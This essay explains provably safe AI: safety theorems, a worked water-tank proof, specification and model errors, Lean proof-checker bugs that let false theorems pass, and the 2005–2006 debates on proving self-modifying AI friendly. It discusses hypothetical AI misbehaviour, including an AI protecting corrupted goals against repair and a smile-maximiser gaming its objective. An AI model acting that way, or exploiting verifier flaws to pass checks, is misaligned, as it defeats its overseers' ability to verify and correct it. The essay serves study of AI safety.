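# Provably safe AI: what a mathematical proof of safety could and could not establish

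## What a proof of safety says and what it assumes

Provably safe AI is the hope that people could formally prove an AI system safe, as engineers prove a chip design correct, rather than rely on testing alone. People debated the idea on mailing lists, blogs and in papers around 2005 and 2006. It returned in the 2020s as "guaranteed safe AI", this time with support from several well-known computer scientists.

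A valid proof that an AI is safe shows that if the world meets certain assumptions, the system will never do certain things. That is a lot to know, but it is narrower than the word "safe" suggests. People choose both the assumptions and the list of forbidden things, and they can get either one wrong even when the reasoning is valid.

### The parts of a safety theorem

The vocabulary here mostly follows *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). A *formal specification* states in mathematical language what a system must or must not do. "The tank always holds less than 100 litres" is easy to specify formally, but "No human comes to harm" is much harder.

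A *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. Proofs about safety usually need one, because a program's outputs are only signals or text. For example, a controller can send a valve the signal "close", but whether the floor gets wet depends on what the valve and the water do. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a proof can relate a program's inputs to its outputs but cannot establish what happens as a result.

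A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a proof of a specification is valid, and the *proof certificate* is the finite object it checks. Anyone can check the certificate again with their own verifier. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one only requires going through it line by line. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base much of their case on this difference. They argue that even a very capable and hostile AI cannot make a false statement provable, so people could accept a certificate from a machine they do not trust.

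The *trusted base* is everything a proof relies on but does not prove: the hardware, the compiler, the verifier and the stated assumptions. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, and the project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists its trusted base, which includes working hardware and correct boot code.

With these parts in hand, every safety theorem has the same form:

> If the assumptions A hold, then program P, running in world model M, satisfies specification S.

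The form stays the same if the specification is about probabilities, such as "the chance of an overflow in any year is below one in a million". In the more compact notation of *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019), it is A → [α]S, where α is the program together with the physics around it and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, while a test covers only the cases someone tried. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Long trials do support statistical claims. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But that conclusion may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave differently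 around such cars.

### A tank that must not overflow

Water tanks are a common example in this field. The one below is adapted from a hot-water tank in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). The original tank holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds, to reduce wear. In the version below, the valve is slow to close instead, which causes much the same difficulty.

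- World model M: once a second the controller reads the level and sends "open" or "close". After "open", at most 2 litres enter during the next second. After "close", the valve takes up to 3 seconds to shut, and up to 2 litres may enter in each of those seconds. A shut valve lets nothing in. People may draw water off at any time, or not at all.
- Program P: send "open" if the level is below 92 litres, and "close" otherwise.
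- Assumptions A: at the start the valve is shut and the tank holds less than 100 litres. The sensor reads the true level, and the controller never misses a second.
- Specification S: the level is always below 100 litres.

The threshold of 92 comes from the worst case. The controller reads a level just under 92 and sends "open", and 2 litres come in before the next reading. It then sends "close", and 6 more litres come in while the valve shuts, which brings the level to just under 100.

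To turn this into a proof, let x be the level at the start of some second. Let r be the number of seconds for which water could still enter if the controller sent nothing but "close" from then on. So r is 3 after a second of "open", drops by one with each second of "close", and stops at 0. The proof needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true through every step. This one works:

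> x + 2r < 100

In words, the water in the tank plus the water that nobody can now stop is less than 100 litres. Under Platzer's rule for loops, the invariant must hold at the start, one pass through the loop must preserve it, and it must imply the specification.

At the start, r = 0 and x < 100, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at some second, and let x′ and r′ be the values one second later.

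- If the controller sends "open", then x < 92. So x′ < 94 and r′ = 3, which gives x′ + 2r′ < 94 + 6 = 100.
- If it sends "close" while water can still enter (r is at least 1), then x′ ≤ x + 2 and r′ = r − 1. So x′ + 2r′ ≤ x + 2 + 2r − 2 = x + 2r, which is below 100 by supposition.
- If it sends "close" and the valve is already shut (r = 0), then x′ ≤ x and r′ = 0, so the sum is again below 100.

By induction, the invariant holds at every second. Since r is never negative, x is below 100 at every second. The same calculation covers the moments between readings.

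This short proof covers every pattern of water use and every closing time up to 3 seconds, for as long as the tank runs. A month of testing might never include a moment when the taps are off, the inflow is at its maximum and the valve is at its slowest, all right after a reading just below 92. More generally, if the inflow is at most F litres a second and the valve takes at most c whole seconds to close, any threshold T is safe as long as T + F(1 + c) ≤ 100.

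Alshiekh and colleagues used an algorithm to solve a game of 602 states between the controller and its environment. The resulting safeguard, which they call a shield, forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow from 93 litres would bring the tank to 99.

### Three ways to break it

Suppose someone offers a shorter proof that uses only x < 100 as the invariant. They argue that the level stays below 100 because it is below 100 now and the controller closes the valve at 92. The theorem is true, but this argument doesn't prove it. A level of 99 with the valve still closing satisfies x < 100, yet the level may be 101 a second later. A verifier rejects the certificate because the step from x < 100 to x′ < 100 is invalid, which it can check without any information about tanks. This kind of fault is called a *proof failure*, and verifiers are designed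 to catch it.

Proof checkers nearly always catch an invalid proof. In July 2026, however, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It exploited a bug in the kernel, or small core, of Lean, a widely used proof checker. The developers fixed the bug one hour after the formal report, according to their own account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug would have let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. An independent checker did not have the bug, but according to the notes, a forger could have combined it with an unrelated bug in that checker.

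Software outside the kernel matters too. A few weeks later, a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed in Lean because of a fault in a function outside the kernel that cuts up strings, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes. So the trusted base includes the verifier and a fair amount of the software around it. The remedy is more checking by separate programs, and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, plans to make independent checking "the default habit".

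If the controller in the valid proof is replaced with one that always sends "close", the proof gets shorter, since no water ever enters the tank. The specification still holds and the verifier accepts the certificate, but the household soon runs out of hot water. This is a *specification error*, a mismatch between what someone formally specified and what people wanted. Alshiekh and colleagues required that their tank never run dry, so the always-closed controller would fail their specification. But their formula has no clause about water temperature, and a verifier can't detect a missing clause because it only checks a program against the clauses it is given.

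Specification errors also occur in professional work. Symbolic Software (2026) found one in the formal specification of a cryptography library, which was meant to match the official standard FIPS 203. One function divides by 2^d and rounds the result, so it should add half the divisor before dividing. The specification added 1664 whatever the divisor was. With d = 1 and an input of 1, the standard gives 1665 and the faulty specification gives 2496. The error had been in the file since its first version. A completed proof against that file would have shown that the code matched the faulty specification rather than the standard.

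In the last break, the program, the proof and the specification stay the same, but the valve wears until it takes 5 seconds to shut. The level can now rise from just under 92 litres to just under 94, and then by another 10 while the valve shuts, to almost 104, so the tank overflows. This is a *model error*, a mismatch between the world model in the proof and the world in which the system runs. The verifier will still accept the certificate, because the certificate concerns the valve in M, not the one on the pipe. Someone has to measure the new closing time before the formula above can give the correct threshold, which is now 88 litres.

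A proof about a model applies to a real system only if the model describes that system accurately. Platzer points out that renaming a verified model's file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it again would not make any car safer. The model doesn't describe a real ball well either, because the proof assumes that each bounce loses no speed. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, gives a more serious example. Formal proofs did not protect against Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that worked because processors did not behave as people's models of them assumed.

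Once engineers know about a discrepancy, they can often account for it in the model. *Towards Verification of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adds uncertain flow rates to a water tank model, and a sensor that may fail to report that the tank is full. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the shielding method of Alshiekh and colleagues to controllers whose observations arrive late. Attempting a proof can also reveal a gap. In *HyPLC* (2019), formal verification showed that the controller of a water-treatment testbed was unsafe because a tank could overflow or run dry without limits on time and flow rate. But no verifier can find a discrepancy that nobody has written down.

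### What "100 percent safe" can describe

A correct proof guarantees that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. The claim that a proof would make an AI 100 percent safe, which people sometimes make, therefore holds only if the assumptions do. The proof about the tank shows that no run in model M reaches 100 litres. Whether the real valve shuts within 3 seconds depends on metal and limescale, and has to be measured. If the verifier made no mistake, the real tank can overflow only when some part of A or M is false. The chance of an overflow is therefore at most the chance that some part of A or M is false, which the proof cannot reduce.

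Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to quantify this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps, as for the tank, and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee is about 92 percent for a day and practically zero for a year. With an ε of one in a billion, it is about 97 percent for a year. These are lower bounds, so the real tank might do far better, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

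The file-compression program lean-zip shows how this works in practice. AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file under a gigabyte always gives back the original. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the result with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later test of more than 105 million automated trials. The trials found no memory faults in the program's own Lean code, which is a very good record for the proofs, but they found two real bugs elsewhere. One was a crash in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a specification. The other was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct.

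In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that provably safe AI is feasible, because a proof depends on its assumptions. He adds that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since people can measure and monitor an assumption once it is written down. Platzer describes monitors, themselves proved correct, that compare a running system with its model. On the tank, such a monitor could raise an alarm if the level was still rising more than 3 seconds after "close". With the worn valve, though, the alarm could come just as the level reached 100 litres, so it would help only if there were a second way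 to stop the water.

The main positions differ on how much of this is achievable for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that a self-improving AI needs proof, while critics at the time doubted that anyone could prove such a machine friendly. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs relative to an explicit world model, and Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AI at human level and beyond. Others would prove critical components and test the rest. The positions also differ on whether undecidability (the fact that no single algorithm answers certain questions correctly for every program) rules out the project, whether an AI could prove its successor safe, whether anyone can define harm or model the world well enough, and whether proofs can reach systems as large as today's.

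## The 2006 case that a self-improving AI needs proof

The early case for proof was mostly about self-modification, in which an AI rewrites its own code or designs a successor. An AI might do this thousands of times, and a mistake at any step could change the AI's goals.

In a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a self-improving AI needs proof. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The finished chapter, Yudkowsky (2008), appeared in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it he uses *Friendly AI* to mean both an AI created with specified, beneficial motives and the knowledge needed to build one.

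People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible, because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its source code to remove any constraint. He replies that an AI able to do this wouldn't necessarily want to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. An AI that wants people to live likewise has a reason not to turn itself into one that doesn't. But it might still damage its goals by accident, for example while trying to make itself faster. Yudkowsky proposes using proof to guard against such accidents.

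### The chip and the three-way division of labour

His model is the way engineers verify a computer chip. The chip in his example has 155 million transistors, and the manufacturer can't patch it once it is made, so it is worth proving the design correct first.

Formal proof suits this job because a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, provided every step is valid. But a person reading ten billion steps would almost certainly miss an error, and the theorem-proving programs of 2006 couldn't find such a proof alone, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. Suppose a program has 10 options at each step. A 20-step proof is then one of 10²⁰ candidates, far too many to search. If someone supplies four evenly spaced intermediate results, or *lemmas*, the program has only five gaps of four steps each to fill, which takes at most 5 × 10⁴, or 50,000,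 attempts.

Human mathematicians can handle much larger theorems than these programs could, but they work informally and sometimes make mistakes. So the engineers have a human choose the next lemma, a complex theorem-prover generate a formal proof of it, and a simple verifier check the steps. As with any proof certificate, only the verifier has to be correct.

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might one day both invent large new designs for its own code, as a human designer does, and check its reasoning with extreme reliability. He calls this "one way a true AI might remain knowably stable in its goals", even after many rewrites.

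He does not develop the idea further in the chapter, apart from pointing to related work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The analogy is also incomplete, because engineers can state exactly what it means for a circuit to multiply two numbers, while an AI would first have to state what it means for its successor to have the same goals. It would then have to prove this about a program that itself relies on proofs, which Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes harder.

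### Why small errors add up

The chip analogy explains how an AI might use proofs, but not why careful testing wouldn't be enough. Michael Wilson, director of research and development at Bitphase AI, gave a reason in 2006 on the "singularity" mailing list.

Wilson was replying to Matt Mahoney, who had written that each AI has to get the next one right and that "You cannot make a mistake anywhere along the chain." Wilson considered what to do if a fully formal theory of Friendly AI turned out to be impossibly difficult. Designers could prove some constraints on the AI's behaviour, then calculate, perhaps with the help of experiments, that it would probably stay Friendly within them. He thought this much better than purely informal methods. His main worry was that any real uncertainty would compound with each rewrite and soon make the calculation useless for an AI that was improving itself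 rapidly. He also thought people were prone to serious mistakes when reasoning about probabilities, even with formal methods.

Wilson gave no figures, but if each rewrite independently has probability p of damaging the AI's goals, and the damage is never repaired, then the goals survive n rewrites with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula limited the guarantee for the water tank, with n counting seconds instead of rewrites.

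| Chance of damage per rewrite | Goals survive 1,000 rewrites | Goals survive 10,000 rewrites | Goals survive 1,000,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

An error rate of one in a thousand might be fine for a single rewrite, but over 1,000 rewrites it makes at least one failure more likely than not. To be 99 percent sure of getting through 10,000 rewrites without a failure, the error rate per rewrite has to be about one in a million. Showing this by testing would take around three million trial rewrites without a failure, because the usual 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after N trials with no failures is about 3/N. Those trials would also have to resemble the real rewrites, which is doubtful if the AI is becoming more capable than anything anyone has tested.

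In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing a paper he wrote with Herreshoff, Yudkowsky explained that a proof is as strong as its axioms, and that if the axioms are true, each step adds no significant chance of failure.

Suppose the verifier is sound and there is a 1 percent chance that the axioms are false. The chance of failure is then at most 1 percent, whether the AI rewrites itself ten times or ten billion times. If each rewrite instead relies on tests with an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of failure is below 1 percent through the tenth rewrite and above it from the eleventh on.

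Yudkowsky limits the claim to certain rewrites, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals. He also expects the early rewrites to happen inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world. He says the paper's mathematics is very different from how a realistic AI would work.

### If the AI can repair its mistakes

The table's figures rest on the assumption that errors are independent and permanent. Wilson makes an exception for flaws that the AI itself fixes quickly and correctly. If the AI catches a fraction c of its errors before they do any harm, the effective error rate drops from p to p(1 − c). With p at one in a thousand and c at 99.9 percent, the rate is one in a million, and the AI again has a 99 percent chance of getting through 10,000 rewrites.

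The error rate might also fall as the AI gets better at programming. If the rate starts at one in a thousand and halves with every rewrite, the chance of ever failing is below 0.2 percent, since 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 and so on adds up to 0.002. So the arithmetic alone doesn't show that an AI without proofs will eventually fail.

It is harder to say whether an AI would repair its goals at all. Wilson points out that to do so, it would need an accurate description of what its designers intended. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) later published, Yudkowsky argued that damaged goals are harder to notice than damaged beliefs. An AI that thinks things fall upward will make bad predictions, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the fault. But if a tenth of its goals change, nothing it observes will show that they are wrong or, as he put it, "reality doesn't bite back." The pill argument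 also suggests that an AI might not repair its goals, because once they have changed, it has as much reason to protect the new goals as it had to protect the old ones.

Errors might also be related in a way that stops them from adding up. One participant in a later online exchange suggested using a martingale, a kind of random process. The AI's condition could be given a score between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe that nothing can undo. If the score starts at 0.99 and each rewrite, on average, leaves it at least as high as before, the chance that it never reaches 0 is at least 99 percent, however many rewrites there are. This is because the average score stays at 0.99 or above and no score can be higher than 1, so at any time the chance that the score is above 0 must be at least 99 percent.

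So uncertainty at every step doesn't have to add up to near-certain failure. But someone would still have to define the score and show that rewrites don't lower it on average, which could be as hard as finding a proof.

### What "provably Friendly" meant

A proof that a rewrite preserves an AI's goals doesn't show that the goals are good. An AI with the goal of turning the Earth into paperclips could use the same method to keep that goal. If the designers specified the original goals wrongly, valid proofs would preserve the error through every rewrite. Yudkowsky's chapter distinguishes technical failure, where the code doesn't work as its programmers think it does, from philosophical failure, where they set out to build the wrong thing. Proofs about rewrites address only technical failure.

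Wilson did not think proof would remove the risk either. He wrote that "Seed AI", meaning an AI designed to improve itself, "is inherently risky" and that "All we can do is compare levels of risk." He considered provable Friendliness the better option "if it's available", but even then he wanted many layers of redundancy.

The meaning of "provably" came up again in Ben Goertzel's 2010 essay against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very fast and end up with no regard for human values. Goertzel complained that people rarely explained the term. He guessed that it might mean safety that follows from mathematical arguments plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable.

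One reader thought Goertzel had misunderstood which proof Yudkowsky wanted. In this reader's view, the AI proves to itself that a rewrite will preserve its values. Its designers don't have to prove that it is harmless, but they need a good understanding of human values before they build it.

This was the reader's interpretation, not a statement by Yudkowsky, but it fits the 2006 chapter well. It also fits Yudkowsky's phrase from the same exchange, "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", although "noncatastrophic" seems to need some account of what a catastrophe is. To prove an AI harmless, its designers would need a formal definition of harm and a world model that connects the AI's outputs to people. A proof by the AI that its next version has the same goals would require much less, but it would also establish much less.

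Neither Yudkowsky nor Wilson promised 100 percent safety in these writings. The phrase "not 100% sure that it's safe", in the 2010 discussion thread *Ben Goertzel*, seems to come from Goertzel's own exaggerated summary of his opponents' view. In the 2013 post, Yudkowsky denied that he was after "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling" and said he wanted to avoid a separate chance of disaster at each rewrite. The chapter doesn't predict success either. In it, Yudkowsky allows that Friendly AI might be humanly impossible, but thinks it more likely that the problem is solvable and nobody will solve it in time.

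Still, it is easy to see why critics thought he was asking for a great deal. In 2006 he offered proof as one way to keep goals stable, but the phrase about provable self-modifications comes from a stronger passage. There he says that building a mind able to rewrite itself with such precision is "the only way I can see" to aim accurately enough for a Friendly AI.

Some readers agreed with aiming for proof but doubted that a complete one was possible. A commenter in the 2010 thread thought it infeasible because nobody had managed one for anything nearly as complex, and added that the proof would be as likely to contain bugs as the program. Checking the proof by machine largely removes that last problem. The same commenter said that an AI that spends longer inspecting each successor makes fewer errors but improves more slowly, which matters if someone else has a copy of the code and is less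 careful.

Other critics later said they would rather have a 40 percent chance of achieving a design that is 40 percent safe than a 10 percent chance of achieving a perfectly safe one. By these rough numbers, the first option has a 16 percent chance of a good outcome and the second has a 10 percent chance. Yudkowsky replied that the 40 percent safety estimate was an illusion. He argued that if a design has an independent chance of going wrong at each rewrite, it is almost certain to fail over a billion rewrites, whatever its designers estimate. His reply is correct for errors that are independent and permanent, but the critics were also considering a slower start, in which people might have time to correct the early systems.

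### From proof to any chance of survival

By October 2013 the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. That month Yudkowsky discussed these questions with several people who doubted his strategy. The others in the discussion were Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director; Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so it may not give the speakers' exact words.

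Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted such guarantees within the conditions they covered. If every draw from a barrel is independent and comes from the same distribution, a thousand successful draws are good evidence about the next one. But the distribution changes once an AI has become far more intelligent.

Yudkowsky's example was an AI that tries to make people smile. At first it can do this only by pleasing them, so it seems to make people happy, and its programmers see it work 10,000 times. Then it becomes able to produce smiles directly, and covers everything in smiley faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found the AI's design strangely poor, and Steinhardt doubted that anything so brittle would become capable enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky said the AI would understand the difference between a smile and happiness perfectly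 well, but the programmers had misunderstood what it was doing.

He was also more specific than in 2006 about what he hoped to prove. The theorems would be about the AI's reasoning, not its environment, which he thought too uncertain to describe in ordinary logic. Ideally, the AI would prove that it will keep updating its beliefs by the rules of probability. Because exact updating takes too much computation, he hoped to prove only that each rewrite can be expected to improve the AI's reasoning without adding a new, independent chance of error.

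When Steinhardt asked about a 99.999 percent guarantee, Yudkowsky said he would be happy to take it, but he didn't believe that statistical testing could provide even a 90 percent guarantee.

Amodei described the disagreement as a choice. Since a general AI is far harder to predict than a Mars rover, people could either try harder to get formal guarantees or move away from them and think in statistical terms. Steinhardt preferred the statistical approach, pointing out that a rover works in an unusually simple environment, so the methods used for it may not carry over to more complicated ones. Muehlhauser thought both approaches were needed. Engineers who send a robot to Mars prove some properties, test other parts statistically and add backup hardware, and he thought a superintelligence would need all of that and a lot more.

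By 2022 Yudkowsky was asking for much less. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he wrote that year, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) will kill everyone. When he calls alignment difficult, he writes, "I am not talking about ideal or perfect goals of 'provable' alignment". He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one crucial engineering task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks anyone who got that far could probably bring the chance of killing everyone below 5 percent with only slightly more effort.

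He has much the same doubts about testing in the 2022 essay, where he argues that an AI's good behaviour at safe levels of ability may not carry over to dangerous ones, and that people won't be able to learn from a failure that kills them. But he no longer asks for any particular method, and writes "I no longer care how it works" about a solution that leaves survivors.

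## The 2005 and 2006 objections to proving an AI friendly

While Yudkowsky was still asking for a proof, several other AI researchers doubted that he could ever have one. Richard Loosemore thought a mind was the wrong kind of thing to prove theorems about, and Shane Legg published a theorem on what mathematics can't establish about intelligent programs. Ben Goertzel later asked what the proof would assume. A practical worry was that someone else would build a powerful AI before the proof was finished.

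### Legg's theorem on prediction

Legg was then a doctoral student in Switzerland, and he later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. A blogger wrote in 2016 that Legg had once sketched a proof that nobody could prove an AI Friendly, but that the sketch didn't hold up. This account is second-hand and omits the argument, so it is weak evidence either way.

Legg's published theorem, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), is about a narrower question concerning programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. A *predictor* reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data, so the limits he finds aren't due to slow computers. The *complexity* of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

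No predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The sequence 101010... makes it wrong every time. Such a program needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

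If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n. That sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about n. No simple predictor can therefore learn *all* sequences up to a high complexity, though simple predictors can learn some very complex ones. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever.

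Predictors that can do this exist, and Legg describes one whose complexity is only a little more than n. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows the ones whose output matches the data. To know how long to wait for them, it needs a built-in count of how many of these programs never stop producing output. No algorithm can compute this count for every n.

Legg's second theorem applies to any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules that never leads to a contradiction) that can express the statement "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". Beyond some value of n, the system can't prove this statement for any p, although it is true of infinitely many predictors.

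1. Choose a large n. Write a search program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It then prints that predictor and stops.
2. The search program is short. It contains the rules of the formal system, some instructions for searching, and the number n. Even if n is a million, writing it down takes only 20 bits.
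3. If the search ever succeeded, the predictor it printed would have a low complexity, since the short search program produces it.
4. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n has a complexity of at least about n. For large n this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds.

Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and computer, the limit is around n = 1,000. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, or about one sentence of English text. He concludes that mathematics can't discover very powerful prediction algorithms. He applies the same conclusion to reinforcement learners, programs that learn which actions bring rewards, because they have to predict those rewards. He also expects work on very general predictors will have to become mostly experimental.

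### Whether the theorem limits proofs of safety

The statement that Legg shows to be unprovable is about a program's capability, specifically how well it predicts. It doesn't describe what the program does with its predictions, and a proof of safety may not need to mention prediction.

In the water tank example, an AI of unknown ability could decide when to open the valve, with an added rule that sends "close" whenever the level is 92 litres or more, whatever the AI chooses. The earlier proof would still work, whether the AI was a genius or chose at random, because the proof relies only on the valve never receiving "open" at 92 litres or above.

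A commenter on the 2016 blog post suggested a more general way around Legg's theorem, which is to prove statements of the form "if this system is capable, it is safe". The theorem doesn't rule these out, because the system's capability is then one of the assumptions A and nobody has to prove it.

Some safety claims depend on capability, though. To avoid every action that would injure someone, an AI has to foresee which actions those are. If it predicts badly, it will injure people no matter how good its goals are, so a proof that it never injures anyone would have to show that it predicts well enough.

 

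Even then, Legg's theorem would apply directly only if the AI had to learn every sequence up to a high complexity, and the sequences that are hard to learn in this sense are very unusual. Legg shows that one simple predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can write in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. For a sequence outside this class, any program that writes it needs at least 2ⁿ steps for infinitely many values of n. When n is 100, that many steps would take a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. It is hard to see why a safe AI would have to predict such sequences.

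Legg considered excluding such sequences, but the problem then becomes trivial because his simple predictor has unlimited time. A more realistic theorem would also have to limit the predictor's resources, and he expected that to be much harder to analyse.

So the theorem is weak evidence against provable safety, and Legg didn't treat it as a reason to neglect safety. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), has a chapter on these limits, but at the end he urges people to prepare for intelligent machines well before they seem close.

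### Loosemore, Wilson and complex systems

Loosemore (2005) raised an objection that doesn't depend on a theorem. He set it out in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI where Yudkowsky also wrote. The objection concerns systems made of many simple parts that adapt and send each other messages. Most of these systems behave chaotically, and some get stuck. A few show orderly large-scale behaviour that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts, and these are the ones he calls complex systems.

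Loosemore's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Yet the grid can contain gliders, which are patterns that travel, and guns that fire one glider after another. He thinks nobody will ever find equations for deriving all such patterns from the rules.

He expects any working AI to be a complex system, because it has to form its own concepts by interacting with the world. Its designers might know that every part follows the rules of probability and still not know what the whole will do. In that case, he writes, "guarantees are impossible", although he allows for "other indications of Friendliness".

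In an earlier message that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that "a 21st-century human" could know the limits of mathematics.

Mathematicians can also prove some things about every pattern in Life, including patterns nobody has discovered. A dead cell comes alive only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, so no pattern can spread by more than one cell per step in any direction. Someone who can't derive all of a system's behaviour may therefore be able to prove that it stays within a certain limit. It is harder to say whether friendliness is more like this speed limit or more like a glider gun.

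In September 2005, Michael Wilson explained on the list that the Singularity Institute didn't need to predict what an AI would do or think. It only needed the AI's goals to stay within certain bounds, and he agreed that predicting much more than this would be impossible. He didn't mind how complex the AI was within those bounds.

The following month, Loosemore wrote that "Proofs are for mathematicians." He compared a proof about an AI's behaviour to a proof that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson replied that this only means a verifiable AI will be more like software than like an organism. Loosemore objected that he had not said this, and Wilson answered that Loosemore's claim implied it.

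Wilson's reply is good but limited. People who can choose which mind to build don't have to prove things about an arbitrary one. Programmers already choose designs they can prove things about. *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, a September 2005 message to the same list, describes a formalism for proving that two parts of a program never interact, even when they share memory.

But the choice may make an AI harder to build. Wilson admitted that the requirements at first seemed to rule out every powerful technique he knew, including genetic algorithms (which improve programs by mutation and selection) and some kinds of neural network. He later came to believe that equally good replacements existed, but called this a personal opinion. He also knew of nobody else working on whether such a design could run on real computers. He accepted that people could probably build an AI without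 meeting these requirements, given "enough brute force, neuroscience and/or luck", but he considered doing so a very bad idea.

Loosemore wanted to experiment instead. He proposed software that would let researchers build 100 different designs, give them the same data and compare them, all within a week. They could also put small systems with different motivations into simple virtual worlds and watch for signs of breakdown. Wilson doubted that people could invent designs that fast unless the designs were very simple or very similar. He also thought that finding a stable, friendly motivational system by trial and error would probably get everyone killed. When Loosemore called the institute's work armchair speculation, Wilson conceded that he had no theory of Friendly AI himself, but said such theories take years of preliminary work.

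Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, repeated the argument the following August. He wrote that an AI whose parts and whole both reasoned by the rules of probability would be unlike any complex system researchers had studied. He challenged anyone who believed in such an AI to build one that formed new abstract concepts, far from anything in its original programming, without becoming complex. Until they did, he wrote, they were relying on blind faith. In a postscript, however, he said he wasn't certain that an AI of this kind must be complex. He thought the evidence suggested it, but "it might not be the case."

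Yudkowsky's chip example shows that a system can have a huge number of parts and still do what its designers proved it would. Chips don't learn their own concepts, though, so the disagreement is about whether learning makes a system too complex for useful proofs. Neither side could settle this in 2006. Since then, the most capable AI systems have been neural networks that people train rather than design part by part. This is closer to the route Wilson warned against than to the one he hoped for, and it makes Loosemore's objection harder to dismiss. It doesn't show that Wilson's preferred route was impossible, since few people tried it.

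### Goertzel on what "provably" means

Goertzel, who was building a general AI system called OpenCog, didn't go as far as Loosemore. In a 2005 message that Wilson quotes, he described emergent behaviour as unpredictable when predicting it from the parts is possible in principle but would take an extreme amount of computation. On this view, a proof about a mind might well exist.

Goertzel complained that nobody had told him what the proof would be about. In 2010, he wrote in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He still hadn't found a clear argument for the "Scary Idea", so he had to construct one himself.

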